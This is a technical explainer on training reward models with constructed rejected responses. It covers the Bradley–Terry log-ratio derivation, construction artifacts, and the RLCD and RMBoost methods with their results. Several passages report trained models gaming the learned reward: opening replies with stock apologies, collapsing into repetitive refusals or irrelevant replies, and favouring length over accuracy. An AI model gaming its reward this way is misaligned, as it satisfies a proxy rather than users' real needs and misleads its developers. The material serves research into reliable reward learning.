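# Rejected responses made by corrupting or re-prompting the model that wrote the chosen response

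## What a reward model learns from constructed pairs

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train a language model through reinforcement learning, which pushes its outputs towards higher scores, or to pick the best of several sampled responses. The reward model learns to score from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse).

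In the classic procedure, a language model (the generator) writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. This is slow and expensive, so developers have looked for ways to do without the person. One way is to make the rejected response bad on purpose, either by giving the generator an opposite prompt or an altered instruction, or by damaging a good answer. The result is called a constructed negative. It has a label by construction, which means the label follows from how the developer made the pair and nobody has to judge the responses.

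The label on a response in a constructed pair records how the response was produced. Whether it also reflects the response's quality depends on how the pair was constructed.

### Scores, judges and the Bradley–Terry loss

The usual reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). To train it on pairs, developers need a rule that connects scores to preferences, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give it in its standard form. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one,

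P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a deficit of 2 points gives 12%. The training loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a single score therefore can't be read as the probability that the response is correct.

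An LLM judge is a language model that compares or scores responses, often after writing out its reasons, and it can serve as a reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges both responses at once, in shuffled order, because judges tend to favour responses in a particular position. The derivation below is for reward models that output a numerical score. Its exact formula doesn't apply to LLM judges, but a judge trained on constructed pairs gets the same labels and the same clues to them.

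RewardBench, a benchmark by Nathan Lambert and colleagues, is a fixed set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The prompts cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The benchmark measures accuracy, the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response higher.

### Two authors or one

The easiest way to get a worse answer without a judge is to ask a weaker model. If GPT-4o writes the chosen response and a small open model writes the rejected one, the label will be right on most prompts. But the two models also differ in vocabulary, length, layout and typical openings. These differences appear in almost every pair, while a clear difference in quality appears only in some, so a reward model can get nearly all the pairs right by recognising which model wrote each response.

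In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how easily chosen responses can be told from rejected ones, using pairs built from 10,000 prompts about safety. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model under training wrote the rejected ones. In another, the model under training wrote all the responses and an existing reward model picked the best and the worst. A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, separated chosen from rejected almost perfectly in the GPT-4o pairs, but its scores for the two sides overlapped in the self-written pairs.

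They then trained models on each set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. On the GPT-4o pairs, the loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. Yet after this training, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave answers with the worst possible harm rating to 56 of 100 jailbreak prompts, compared with 16 after training on self-written pairs.

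The comparison isn't entirely clean, because a reward model labelled the self-written pairs while authorship alone labelled the others. When a reward model picked both responses from a pool of eleven models, including GPT-4o, the figure was 30%, so the labelling probably explains a good part of the gap. It is also unclear which cues revealed the source of each response. In a related set, which paired human-approved responses with a model's own, Wang and colleagues tried matching the average lengths, stripping out odd formatting, and keeping only pairs of equal relevance. Removing these cues one at a time did not help, as the attack success rate went from 51% to 49%, 60% and 53% respectively. Benchmarks may contain the same kind of cue, since Ma and colleagues describe RewardBench as using a smaller model to get its rejected responses.

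When one generator writes both responses, authorship no longer predicts the label, and the two share the same vocabulary, layout habits and gaps in knowledge. They still differ in the conditions under which they were written, and this difference leaves marks in the text. A model told to be unhelpful may become curt or theatrical. A model that rewrites a good answer to make it less clear may also make it longer. Such a feature, which marks a response as a constructed negative without making it worse, is a construction artifact. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers so that one quality gets worse, and acknowledges that other attributes may shift along with it.

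### Four constructions on one question

For example, suppose the question is "How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth?" and the chosen answer is "About 8 minutes 20 seconds, because the distance is 150 million km and light travels 300,000 km a second." Here is how each of the main constructions might produce a rejected answer.

| Construction | What the generator gets | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
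| Opposite prompts | The question, with a note asking for an unhelpful reply (for the chosen answer, the note asks for a helpful one) | "It takes as long as it takes. Space is big." |
| Altered instruction | "How long does sunlight take to reach Mars?" | "About 12 minutes 40 seconds: the distance is 228 million km and light covers 300,000 km a second." |
| Planted error | The chosen answer, with a request to change one fact | "About 18 minutes 20 seconds: the distance is 150 million km and light covers 300,000 km a second." |
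| Degradation by degrees | The chosen answer, with a request to make it worse step by step | "About 8 minutes 20 seconds." Then "A few minutes." Then "Not long." |

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) generates the chosen and rejected responses with opposite prompts, so the label is reliable only if the generator follows both. The two responses are likely to differ in tone, and the reward model may learn that difference instead of the intended one.

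To train LLM judges, *Self-Taught Evaluators* makes rejected responses by altering the instruction and having the generator answer the altered version as well as it can. The rejected response's only flaw is that it answers a different question. The label depends on the two questions having different answers, and a reader who cannot see the original question has little basis for telling which response was rejected.

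The label for a planted error is correct only if the edit introduces a real mistake. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model for a continuation that closely resembles the original text but contains factual inaccuracies or unsafe content. Such an edit can leave a contradiction in the response. In the sunlight example, the planted "18 minutes" contradicts the working next to it, because light travelling at 300,000 km a second covers 150 million km in 500 seconds. A natural error, one that a model makes while trying to answer correctly, would often look different. A model that misremembers the distance as 330 million km will calculate correctly from there and arrive at 18 minutes 20 seconds without contradicting itself.

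Degrading a response in steps produces a ranking, and any two responses in it can form a pair. For all the labels to be correct, every step must make the response worse. In the example, the responses also get shorter at each step, so a reward model could reproduce the ranking from length alone.

All four methods can produce a rejected response that is no worse than the chosen one, which makes the label wrong. A weak generator may ignore the note and give the right answer. The altered question may turn out to be a paraphrase ("How many minutes does light from the Sun need to get to us?"), so its answer is just as good. Some readers would prefer the bare "About 8 minutes 20 seconds" to the version with the working. Yang and colleagues print a pair from real data in which the prompt for an unhelpful reply produced the more useful one.

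*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly swapped a share of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. At 10% swapped labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved at about 16% swapped labels for a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and at about 33% for one built on the larger Gemma-2-2B. Random swaps are milder than the errors in constructed pairs because they affect every cue alike. When a constructed negative is no worse than the chosen response, there is no quality difference to learn from, but the artifact still marks the rejected response, so the pair teaches only the artifact.

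### Why the reward is a log-ratio

We can make precise the idea that the reward model learns which process wrote a response. Suppose that for each prompt x, the chosen response comes from a distribution p⁺(y|x) and the rejected response comes independently from another distribution p⁻(y|x). This assumption fits pairs made with opposite prompts well, because the generator writes each response without seeing the other.

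Fix the prompt and consider any two responses, a and b. They can meet in a training pair in two ways:

- a is chosen and b is rejected, with probability p⁺(a) p⁻(b);
- b is chosen and a is rejected, with probability p⁺(b) p⁻(a).

Write d for the score difference r(a) − r(b). The two cases together contribute to the expected loss

−p⁺(a) p⁻(b) log σ(d) − p⁺(b) p⁻(a) log σ(−d).

This is the loss of an ordinary coin-guessing problem, and it is lowest when σ(d) equals the true share of cases in which a is the chosen one:

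σ(d) = p⁺(a) p⁻(b) / [ p⁺(a) p⁻(b) + p⁺(b) p⁻(a) ].

Solving for d gives

d = log [ p⁺(a) p⁻(b) / ( p⁺(b) p⁻(a) ) ] = [ log p⁺(a) − log p⁻(a) ] − [ log p⁺(b) − log p⁻(b) ].

The right-hand side is a quantity that depends only on a, minus the same quantity for b. So one scoring function can hit the optimum for every pair of responses at once:

r(x, y) = log p⁺(y|x) − log p⁻(y|x) + c(x).

The term c(x) is a constant for each prompt that does not affect the loss. The result assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent the ratio, and two distributions that overlap (where p⁻ is zero and p⁺ is not, the ideal score is infinite). A real reward model only approximates this result.

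The reward measures which process wrote the response. Because the formula has no term for quality, the reward measures quality only so far as quality separates the two processes. The penalty for a fault depends on how much more often it occurs on the rejected side, not on how serious it is. A misspelling and a dangerous drug dose get the same penalty if one is as common as the other on each side. A fault that is equally common on both sides gets no penalty, even if it is the one users care about most. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise warns that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach format or coarse refusal but not subtle truthfulness.

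The result is less surprising given that the same loss has an older use in generative adversarial networks. In these, one network produces fake samples, such as images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) proposed discriminators that work on the difference between the score of a real sample and that of a fake one. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives the standard version's loss as minus the log of the sigmoid of that difference. If the chosen response is treated as the real sample and the rejected response as the fake one, this is the Bradley–Terry loss, so a reward model on constructed pairs trains in the same way as such a discriminator.

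Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove the corresponding theorem for direct preference optimization (DPO). If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, DPO implicitly learns the reward log(p⁺/p⁻), whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) starts instead from the behaviour the trained model should end up with. It shows that when the chosen responses come from the starting model, only one distribution of rejected responses produces that behaviour, so in this setup the choice of rejected responses specifies the reward.

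*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that, even with human labels, the best Bradley–Terry reward depends on the distribution that the responses came from when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. But human judgements still pull the reward towards what people prefer. When labels are assigned by construction, the reward depends only on the distributions of chosen and rejected responses.

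### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model can detect only two features of a response. One is an error, which appears in 55% of rejected responses and 5% of chosen ones. The other is a harmless phrase, such as "It is worth remembering that", which the generator happens to use when writing a bad answer. The phrase appears in 60% of rejected responses and 5% of chosen ones. The two features are independent among rejected responses and among chosen ones.

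Independence means that the log-ratios add up. For a correct answer that contains the phrase, the reward is

log(0.95 / 0.45) + log(0.05 / 0.60) = 0.75 − 2.48 ≈ −1.74.

For a wrong answer without the phrase it is

log(0.05 / 0.55) + log(0.95 / 0.40) = −2.40 + 0.87 ≈ −1.53.

The wrong answer wins. All four combinations, with c(x) set to zero:

| Response | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Reward |
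|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no phrase | 90.25% | 18% | 1.61 |
| Wrong, no phrase | 4.75% | 22% | −1.53 |
| Correct, with phrase | 4.75% | 27% | −1.74 |
| Wrong, with phrase | 0.25% | 33% | −4.88 |

In this example, the phrase outweighs the error only because it is slightly more common among rejected responses, at 60% against 55%. If the phrase appeared in fewer than 55% of them, the correct answer would score higher. In practice nobody knows these rates, and artifacts can easily be more regular than faults. A generator may fail to produce a detectable error nearly half the time, as here, and still use the same tone every time it tries to produce one.

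Ordinary validation would not reveal the problem. On fresh pairs constructed the same way, this reward model ranks 78% correctly, ties on 19% and ranks 3% incorrectly, for an accuracy of 88% if ties are broken at random.

### When the rejected response is an edit of the chosen one

Planting errors in the chosen response or degrading it breaks the independence assumption, because the rejected response is made from the chosen one. The optimal reward therefore need not be the log-ratio.

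Suppose there are only two possible answers, a and b, and the edit always turns one into the other. If the chosen answer is a in 80% of pairs and b in 20%, the rejected answer is b in 80% and a in 20%. The log-ratio formula then scores a above b by log 16, or 2.77. But a beats b in 80% of pairs, and the score difference that fits this is log 4, or 1.39.

Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, worked out the general rule for a related problem in statistics, where a model learns a distribution by telling data apart from noisy copies of the same data. Translated to preference pairs, with e(b|a) for the probability that the edit turns a into b, the best score difference is

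d = log p⁺(a) − log p⁺(b) + log e(b|a) − log e(a|b).

If edits are equally likely in both directions, the last two terms cancel and the reward becomes log p⁺, a measure of how typical a response is of the chosen side. Ceylan and Gutmann can choose symmetric noise or correct for asymmetry by including the edit probabilities in their formula. Standard reward model training has no such correction, and a rule that plants errors turns right answers into wrong ones but never the reverse. Then e(a|b) is zero, the ideal difference is infinite, and the gap that a trained model ends up with depends more on when training stopped than on how bad the error is.

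Editing also has the advantage that the two responses are identical except where one was edited, so topic, length and layout mostly match and cannot predict the label. An experiment in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is consistent with this. It learned a reward for solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding solutions with corrupted numbers and symbols to the training data raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.47 to 0.54. With the full set of corruptions, its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

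The drawback is that the edit is now the only difference between the two responses, so any trace of it stands out. A reward model trained on thousands of answers like the one with "18 minutes 20 seconds" could learn to check the fact, but it could also learn to detect numbers that don't fit the surrounding text. The second method works just as well on these pairs but fails when a mistake is consistent with the rest of the answer.

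### Two tests for artifacts

A response-only test measures how well a trained classifier can tell chosen from rejected responses without seeing the prompt or, in tasks like summarising, the source document. High accuracy means that a reward model could do well on the pairs without using the prompt, but not that a given reward model does so. It also does not prove that the cue is an artifact, since many real faults, such as an insult or a contradiction, are visible in the response alone. In the two-feature example, a classifier that sees only the phrase is right 77.5% of the time. If the error is also visible without the prompt, the best possible classifier reaches 86%, partly by detecting real errors.

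A result near chance is also informative, but it does not rule out artifacts. A stronger classifier may detect some that a weak one missed. Other artifacts can be detected only by comparing the response with the prompt. For example, an answer to an altered instruction may share fewer words with the original question than the chosen answer does, and a classifier that isn't given the question cannot detect that difference.

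Researchers can also withhold the user's profile instead of the prompt. In Personalized RewardBench, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in each pair. It wrote the chosen response from a list of what a particular user wanted, and had to avoid those things in the rejected one. Ma and colleagues then gave reward models and judges the question and the responses but not the user's profile, which in principle leaves them little basis for choosing. The best of them still picked the chosen response in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the topic. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what these users wanted and what people generally like, and they report checks that rule out a stylistic shortcut. They may well be right, but human raters gave the rejected responses 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.9 to 5.0, so the two sides were not quite equal in general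 quality. The best-scoring judge was also Gemini-3-Flash, which had written the pairs.

In the transfer test, a researcher trains a reward model on constructed negatives and tests it on natural errors, meaning wrong responses that a model wrote while trying to answer correctly. The labels come from an answer key or from people. Ye and colleagues describe the sign of a shortcut as far lower accuracy on data where the cue no longer goes with the label than on data like the training set. Good transfer is direct evidence that the model has learned something about real faults, which no response-only test can provide. Poor transfer is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the artifact, or it may have learned to find planted errors well but natural errors are of a different kind.

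Good transfer does not rule out an artifact, either. Suppose the telltale phrase appears in a share q of natural answers, right and wrong alike. The reward model from the example misranks a right and a wrong answer only when the right one has the phrase and the wrong one lacks it, which happens with probability q(1 − q). That is 25% if half of all answers contain the phrase, 16% if a fifth do, and zero if none do. In the last case, the model gets a perfect score even though it has learned the artifact. The artifact can still affect a generator trained with that reward model. If a harmless phrase is typical of *chosen* responses, the model rewards it, and the generator can learn to use it far more often than any answer in the test set did.

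## RLCD: one model given opposite prompts

Yang and colleagues proposed Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation (RLCD) in 2023 as an alternative to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a generator writes two responses to the same prompt and a language model picks the better one. This works badly with small models because the two responses are often equally good or equally bad, and a weak judge's choice between them is then close to random. In one of their examples, a user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone, and both responses help. LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, still gave the second a 58% chance of being better, which was further from 50% than its score for most pairs.

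RLCD does without the judge. The generator writes the two responses from two different prompts, and the prompt determines the label.

### From two prompts to a reward

Yang and colleagues start with a pretrained model that has not been trained as an assistant. They give it two copies of a conversation transcript that ends where the assistant is about to reply. Just before the final colon, they add "(harmless response)" to the first copy and "(harmful response)" to the second, and the model continues both. The first continuation becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one, regardless of what they say. For the user with the damaging claim, the first prompt produced a warning about the consequences and the second produced encouragement.

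RLCD then trains a copy of LLaMA-7B on these pairs to score responses. It trains another copy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the scores as the reward and a penalty to keep that copy close to the original model. In some runs LLaMA-30B writes the pairs instead, but the model being trained is always LLaMA-7B.

RLCD was tested on three tasks, each with about 40,000 prompts: writing harmless replies in conversations that are often offensive, writing helpful replies to questions, and outlining stories. For harmlessness, each pair of responses used one of 16 pairs of descriptions, picked at random. Helpfulness used a single pair of descriptions. Outlining used three pairs, whose descriptions form the opening words of the responses.

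| Task | Added for the chosen response | Added for the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | (harmless, helpful response) | (harmful, unhelpful response) |
| Harmlessness | (thoughtful response) | (thoughtless response) |
| Harmlessness | (politically correct response) | (racist, sexist, socially biased response) |
| Helpfulness | (giving a helpful response) | (giving an unhelpful response) |
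| Outlining | Here is a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns: | Here is a very generic outline: |

Yang and colleagues set two criteria for the positive and negative prompts. The positive one should be more likely to produce the wanted attribute, and the two should otherwise look as similar as possible.

Keeping the prompts similar is an early defence against construction artifacts. The ideal reward is a log-ratio between the two processes, so it includes every difference between them, wanted or not. If the negative prompt were also longer or more casual, the rejected responses might be too, and the reward model would learn to penalise those traits. Changing only one word in the prompt removes this source of differences. Yang and colleagues suggest that it is often better to put more effort into making the prompts similar than into making them contrast, because even a small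 hint in the prompt had a large effect.

They didn't follow this rule strictly. "Politically correct" and "racist, sexist, socially biased" differ in length and tone as well as meaning. In conversations with several turns, they also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies to sharpen the contrast. A useful side effect is that both prompts contain the same phrases in swapped places.

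### What similar prompts do not prevent

Two nearly identical prompts can produce responses that differ in unwanted ways. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues noticed that the trained model quickly learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because this raised the reward. They removed many mentions of politeness from the descriptions, which fixed the problem, but they had noticed it only because reinforcement learning exaggerated it.

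The paper's printed examples show other traces. One rejected response from LLaMA-30B, to a user who wants to vandalise a mailbox, contains the phrase "unethical, immoral, illegal desires". One of the 16 negative descriptions is "(illegal, unethical, immoral response)", so the generator probably copied the words from its prompt. A reward model that learns to penalise those words may also penalise a good refusal that calls the plan unethical.

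The harmlessness model trained on pairs from LLaMA-7B also became repetitive. In a sample of 10,000 words from its replies, 11% were distinct, compared with 23% for the untrained model and 26% for the RLAIF model. The training pairs were at least as varied as those for RLAIF, so the repetition must have arisen later, when the model adapted to the reward. Yang and colleagues attribute it to similarly worded refusals, many of them correct.

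A separate experiment used descriptions that mention only harm, such as "(non-toxic response)". The trained model then often gave irrelevant replies, since a meaningless reply is rarely harmful. These prompts did not make the rejected responses less relevant than the chosen ones, so the reward model got little training signal to penalise irrelevance.

The difference in length is harder to interpret. On helpfulness, the model trained on pairs from LLaMA-7B wrote 118 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, compared with 79 for the untrained model and 35 for RLAIF. Yang and colleagues say that longer answers may be more helpful. Their example, an answer about Thomas Edison's inventions, is fuller than the other models' one-line replies, but it also credits Edison with the video camera, which dates from the age of television. A longer answer with more false claims can still score higher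 if the pairs trained the reward model to favor detail but did little to train it to favor accuracy.

One can also clean the responses after writing them. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a dataset of code pairs made by putting bugs into programs and then removing giveaways, such as comments about the error, so that style would not reveal the label. Matching the prompts takes less work, but it does not remove any traces from the responses.

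### Prompt labels against AI labels

Yang and colleagues compared the finished models by having human raters judge 200 pairs of outputs per task and GPT-4 judge 1,000. The two systems' human scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. When LLaMA-7B wrote the training pairs, RLCD clearly beat RLAIF, scoring 5.62 on harmlessness, 5.88 on helpfulness and 5.97 on outlines. With LLaMA-30B, RLCD's lead nearly disappeared (4.71, 4.51 and 4.76).

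Part of the gain at 7B might have come from the positive prompt alone. The paper tested this by giving RLAIF the positive prompt for both of its samples, and GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 81% to 90% of comparisons on the three tasks. RLCD also beat a model trained only to imitate the chosen responses, so the rejected responses contributed to the gain.

However, RLCD changes both how the generator writes the responses and where the label comes from. The rescoring variant separates these changes by keeping the responses from the opposite prompts but replacing their labels with ones from the language model, as in RLAIF. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred ordinary RLCD.

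| RLCD compared with | Pairs written by | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | LLaMA-7B | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Rescoring variant | LLaMA-7B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| RLAIF | LLaMA-30B | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Rescoring variant | LLaMA-30B | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

At 7B, labelling pairs by prompt works much better than rescoring them. The rescored pairs contain the same text, so the difference comes entirely from the labels. LLaMA-7B is much more reliable at writing a worse response on request than at recognising one. At 30B the two methods are close on harmlessness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 evaluations favour rescoring narrowly on helpfulness and by 64% to 36% on outlines.

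RLCD's results against RLAIF and against the rescoring variant are also very similar at 30B, which suggests that at that size the source of the labels mattered more than how the responses were written. But GPT-4 may not be a reliable judge here. On outlines from the 30B runs of RLCD and RLAIF, it agreed with the human raters only 59% of the time, and the raters slightly preferred RLCD.

Rescoring may have another advantage, which Yang and colleagues do not discuss. When the prompt sets the label, any trace of the negative prompt is always on the rejected side. A judge would choose some of the responses written under the negative prompt, so the trace would predict the label less well. This helps only if the judge is good enough and isn't misled by the same trace.

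### Agreement with human labels

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the preference models transferred to ordinary responses. Using 2,000 pairs that people had labelled, they counted how often each model gave the human choice the higher score.

| Task | Pairs written by | RLCD | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-7B | 52.4% | 35.6% |
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-30B | 55.9% | 45.7% |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-7B | 64.4% | 60.6% |
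| Helpfulness | LLaMA-30B | 66.7% | 66.2% |

RLCD is ahead in every row, but 52.4% is only slightly above chance. On 2,000 pairs, it means 1,048 correct answers, where random guessing would get about 1,000. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from just over 50% to nearly 55%. The 30B model's 55.9% is clearly better than chance, but its choices still differ from people's on 44% of pairs. On helpfulness at 30B, RLCD leads RLAIF by ten pairs, which is well within the noise.

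The large gap on harmlessness at 7B has more to do with RLAIF's failure than with RLCD's success. A model that is right 35.6% of the time has learned something about harm, but backwards: reversing all its verdicts would give 64.4%, well above RLCD. Yang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. When they added worked examples to the scoring prompt, RLAIF at 30B rose to 57.0%, slightly above RLCD. (The model trained with that reward then fell into answering almost everything with an apology and an offer to ask questions.)

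Much of the weak agreement probably comes from wrong labels. Yang and colleagues checked the constructed pairs with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. Its preferences matched RLCD's labels on 54% of harmlessness pairs at 7B and 60% at 30B, and on 68% and 74% of helpfulness pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the true figures may be higher. Still, the match is low for labels that are supposed to follow from the construction, and the preference models are more accurate where it is higher.

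Although the reward model performed close to chance, GPT-4 judged the model trained with it more harmless than untrained LLaMA-7B in 83% of comparisons. One possible reason is that people often had to choose between two poor responses or two acceptable ones. A reward model may fail on these pairs but still identify a plain refusal, which is enough to push a model towards refusing.

A stronger generator follows its prompts better, but not perfectly. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the construction with Yi-34B-Chat, a model already trained as an assistant. GPT-4's judgments matched the labels on 75.5% of a sample, and those of PairRM, a reward model, on only 56.5%. They also found that responses tended to collapse into the pattern named in the added description, regardless of the question. Agreement rose to 91.5% and 85.5% when the generator first wrote down how one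 might answer the particular question well or badly.

They then trained a model on each set of pairs with DPO and measured the accuracy of its implicit reward on ordinary responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. Accuracy was 62.3% with RLCD pairs, 53.2% with RLAIF pairs and 68.7% with UltraFeedback's own training pairs. With this stronger generator, too, RLCD transferred better than AI-labeled ordinary samples.

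### Clean labels or close calls

Making the two prompts more different makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the responses easier to tell apart. A classifier usually learns most from examples near its decision boundary, which in RLCD are pairs of about equally good responses. Yang and colleagues accept fewer of these pairs to get more reliable labels, reasoning that a model learns nothing from a close pair if its label is random.

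An appendix to the RLCD paper analyzes this with a simple mathematical model. Each response has a true value for the desired attribute, such as harmlessness. For a given prompt, these values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean that depends on the prompt. An AI judge estimates each value with a normally distributed error, also with standard deviation 1, and picks the response with the higher estimate.

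In RLAIF, both responses come from the same prompt, so their true values have the same mean. The judge labels 75% of pairs correctly. On hard pairs, whose true values differ by at most 0.2, it labels only 52.8% correctly because its errors are much larger than the difference.

RLCD has no judge, so everything depends on the gap δ between the means of the two prompts. The share of correct labels is

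P(correct) = Φ(δ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 50% for no gap and 98% for a gap of 3. One might expect hard pairs to remain coin flips, but they don't. If the true values of two responses are a distance d apart, the chosen one is better with probability

σ(δd) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δd)).

With a gap of 3, this averages 57.4% over the hard pairs, above the judge's 52.8%. Even among near-ties, the response to the positive prompt is more likely to be slightly better than slightly worse.

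However, RLCD makes hard pairs rare. In this model they make up about 11% of the pairs in RLAIF but only about 1% in RLCD with a gap of 3, so the reward model trains on few of them. The gap of 3 is also optimistic, since it implies that 98% of labels are correct. Using the label accuracies measured with the separate reward model for helpfulness at 30B (74% for RLCD and 66% for RLAIF) gives about 52% on hard pairs for both methods, so the advantage nearly vanishes.

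A more basic limitation is that moving the prompts apart in this model changes only how harmless the responses are. Real prompts also change tone, length and wording, and a stronger contrast may well increase these differences too. The calculation leaves out this drawback, which matters most for artifacts.

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models should get weaker contrasts, because their responses vary less and a smaller gap is enough to keep the labels accurate. They did not test this, and their 30B runs used the same prompts as their 7B runs. A variant in *EvoLM* (2026) shows one way to weaken the contrast. It includes a grading rubric only in the prompt for the chosen response, so neither prompt asks for a bad response. *EvoLM*'s main run instead pairs a model's current responses with its earlier ones.

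### RMBoost: a second response written against the first

In RLCD, the generator writes the rejected response without seeing the chosen one. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead show the generator the first response and ask it for a second that is better or worse in particular ways.

The generator first writes a response normally. The developer then sets the label to "more preferred" or "less preferred". The generator next gets the question, its first response, the label and a list of aspects, such as relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. If the label is "less preferred", it must pick a few of these aspects and write a version that falls short on them.

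The workshop version of *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example based on a Reddit post. The poster's parents had a breakdown and called a roadside assistance service, but a police officer made them use an expensive tow truck instead. The good summary mentions all this. The worse one, meant to be less complete and accurate, leaves out the call for assistance and the order to move the car. It ends with the same two sentences as the good summary but is shorter, at 69 words to 86. A reward model could learn from this pair to penalize missing key facts, or just to penalize shorter summaries.

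The second response can be better or worse than the first. If developers produce both kinds equally often, generic signs of rewriting don't help the reward model predict which response is labeled as rejected. Signs that appear only when the generator makes a response worse, such as reduced length, can still help it do so.

Shen and colleagues used PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, to write the pairs, and trained four small reward models on them. The tests covered question answering (QA Feedback), general requests (UltraFeedback) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). The test pairs consist of ordinary responses, so this is again a transfer test. These are the accuracies for one of the four, Gemini-Nano-1:

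| Training data | QA Feedback | UltraFeedback | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| RLAIF pairs only | 56.3% | 62.9% | 68.8% |
| RLCD pairs only | 60.2% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| RMBoost pairs only | 61.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Original and RLCD pairs | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Original and RMBoost pairs | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |

Constructed pairs alone do worse than the original pairs, but adding them to the original pairs helps. RMBoost's lead over RLCD is small. Across four reward models and three datasets, RMBoost is ahead in seven of the twelve comparisons on constructed data alone, RLCD is ahead in four, and one is a tie. With the original data mixed in, RMBoost leads in eleven and ties in one, but seven of the twelve margins are below one percentage point. For every reward model except Gemma 2B, nearly all the scores are whole multiples of 1/256, which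 suggests that each score comes from a few hundred test pairs. If so, a single pair could account for a gap of 0.4 points.

The list of aspects seems to matter. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with general words like "good" and "bad", accuracy fell from 68.0% to 63.7% on QA Feedback and by about 2 points on the other two datasets.

In the main experiments, an AI judge checked every pair and discarded those where it disagreed with the label set by construction. It discarded about 25% of RMBoost pairs but less than 5% of RLCD pairs. Shen and colleagues think this is because RLCD changes only one aspect at a time. But the RLCD prompt they print for question answering lists several kinds of fault, as their RMBoost prompt does. It seems at least as likely that their RLCD pairs were easier to tell apart, since the model was told outright to write a bad response. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports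 an unsuccessful attempt to get subtly wrong answers from strong models this way. Skipping the check lowered RMBoost's score by about 1 point at most, so either the discarded pairs did little harm or the judge was often wrong about them.

### Distribution shift against label noise

Shen and colleagues explain their results as a tradeoff between wrong labels and distribution shift. Labeling ordinary samples trains the reward model on the kind of responses it will later have to score, but some of the labels are wrong. Generating responses to fit a chosen label makes more of the labels correct, but causes a distribution shift because the responses differ from those the reward model will later score.

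They express both errors as a weight β on each training pair, equal to the probability of the pair under the construction divided by its probability in correctly labelled ordinary data. Training on constructed pairs is then the same as training on ordinary pairs with these weights, and the ideal weight is 1. In RLAIF, a wrongly labelled pair gets an enormous weight, because it would almost never occur in correctly labelled data. For RLCD, with I₊ and I₋ for the positive and negative prompts, the weight comes down to

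β = [ P(y₁|x, I₊) / P(y₁|x) ] × [ P(y₂|x, I₋) / P(y₂|x) ],

so both responses contribute a shift. For RMBoost, only the second response does:

β = P(y₂|x, y₁, label, aspects) / P(y₂|x).

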